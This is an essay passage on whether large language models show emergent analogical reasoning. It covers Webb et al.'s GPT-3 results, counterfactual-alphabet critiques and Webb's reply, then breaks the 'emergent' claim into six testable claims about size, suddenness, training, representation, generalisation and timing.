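Solving an analogy problem means finding a relation in one place and applying it in another. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb et al. (2022) gave several kinds of analogy problem to people and to a version of GPT-3. One kind was a text version of the matrix puzzles in a standard intelligence test, where the solver works out the rules of a grid and fills in the missing entry. GPT-3 matched or beat the human participants in most settings. Webb and colleagues concluded that such models "have acquired an emergent ability" to solve many kinds of analogy problem without direct training.

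"Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models" investigates whether human cognitive abilities might arise in a general-purpose model given enough training data, so "emergent" here mainly means untaught. The paper mainly compares a model with people, not models of different sizes, so it isn't evidence that the ability appears only above some size. A good score also doesn't show that the model has a general concept of a relation such as "the next one along", because it might know many particular sequences instead.

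Critics tested this with letter-string problems. If abcd changes to abce, then ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moves forward by one. If the problem uses a made-up alphabet in which m and x have traded places, the answer becomes ijkx. Someone who understands the relation can apply it to the new alphabet, but someone who has only memorised that m follows l will get it wrong.

Hodel and West (2023) and Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave GPT models problems with rearranged alphabets, and the models did considerably worse. Lewis and Mitchell also tested people, who continued to do well. In a later paper on analogies between stories, they found that the order of the answer options affected the models' choices but not people's. They took these results as evidence that the models' ability was less general than Webb and colleagues had suggested.

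In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also require keeping track of each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are bad at this kind of counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the rearranged problems about as well as people did. In their view, the models had understood the relation but failed at the counting.

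This reply is reasonable. As in the spider example, a model can fail a test of one concept because it lacks another skill. GPT-4 still had to work out the rule before it could write useful code. But GPT-4 is a newer model and had an additional tool, so its result doesn't show that the original GPT-3 had a general concept of succession. The critics' results don't show that GPT-3 lacked one either, only that its success on ordinary alphabets was not enough to establish one.

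Both sides compared outputs, and the reply acknowledges that a full account will have to "go beyond behavioral evaluations by examining the internal mechanisms". It also suggests that in-context learning may depend on analogical reasoning, because a model that learns from examples has to recognise what they have in common. If so, the claim that a model solves analogies through in-context learning would not rule out analogical reasoning.

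### Rewriting a claim about analogies

*LLM2IR* (2026) calls analogical reasoning emergent because "it arises spontaneously at sufficient scale, without direct supervision on analogical tasks". It adds that performance improves sharply only beyond a certain number of parameters. Together these sentences make claims about model size, sudden improvement and the absence of direct supervision, and they imply that large models have a concept of relations that small ones lack.

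A large model may complete "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to?" with "Japan", but this alone is a poor test of whether it uses the first pair. The model could ignore Paris and France and still answer "Japan", because Japan is what people most often mention with Tokyo. A better test would also ask "Paris is to French as Tokyo is to?", where the answer should be "Japanese". A model that gets both right must be using the first pair.

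With this example, one can replace the original claim with six separate ones.

1. **Size.** Among models with the same design and training data, those below a stated size do no better than guessing on pairs of problems like the two above, and those above it do better. This requires several random seeds at each size.
2. **Suddenness.** The improvement between two neighbouring sizes is much larger than between any others, including when the researchers measure the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.
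3. **Teaching.** Models still solve these problems after researchers remove analogy exercises from the training text and train them again.
4. **Representation and use.** While a model reads the first pair, a probe can identify the relation between the two words. If researchers replace "city and country" with "city and language" in the activations, the answer for Tokyo changes from "Japan" to "Japanese".
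5. **New cases.** The same intervention works for cities that the probe's training examples did not include, and the model can apply relations between invented words that the prompt defines.
6. **Time.** In each training run, the intervention first works at a stated checkpoint, which researchers report separately from the checkpoint at which accuracy rises.
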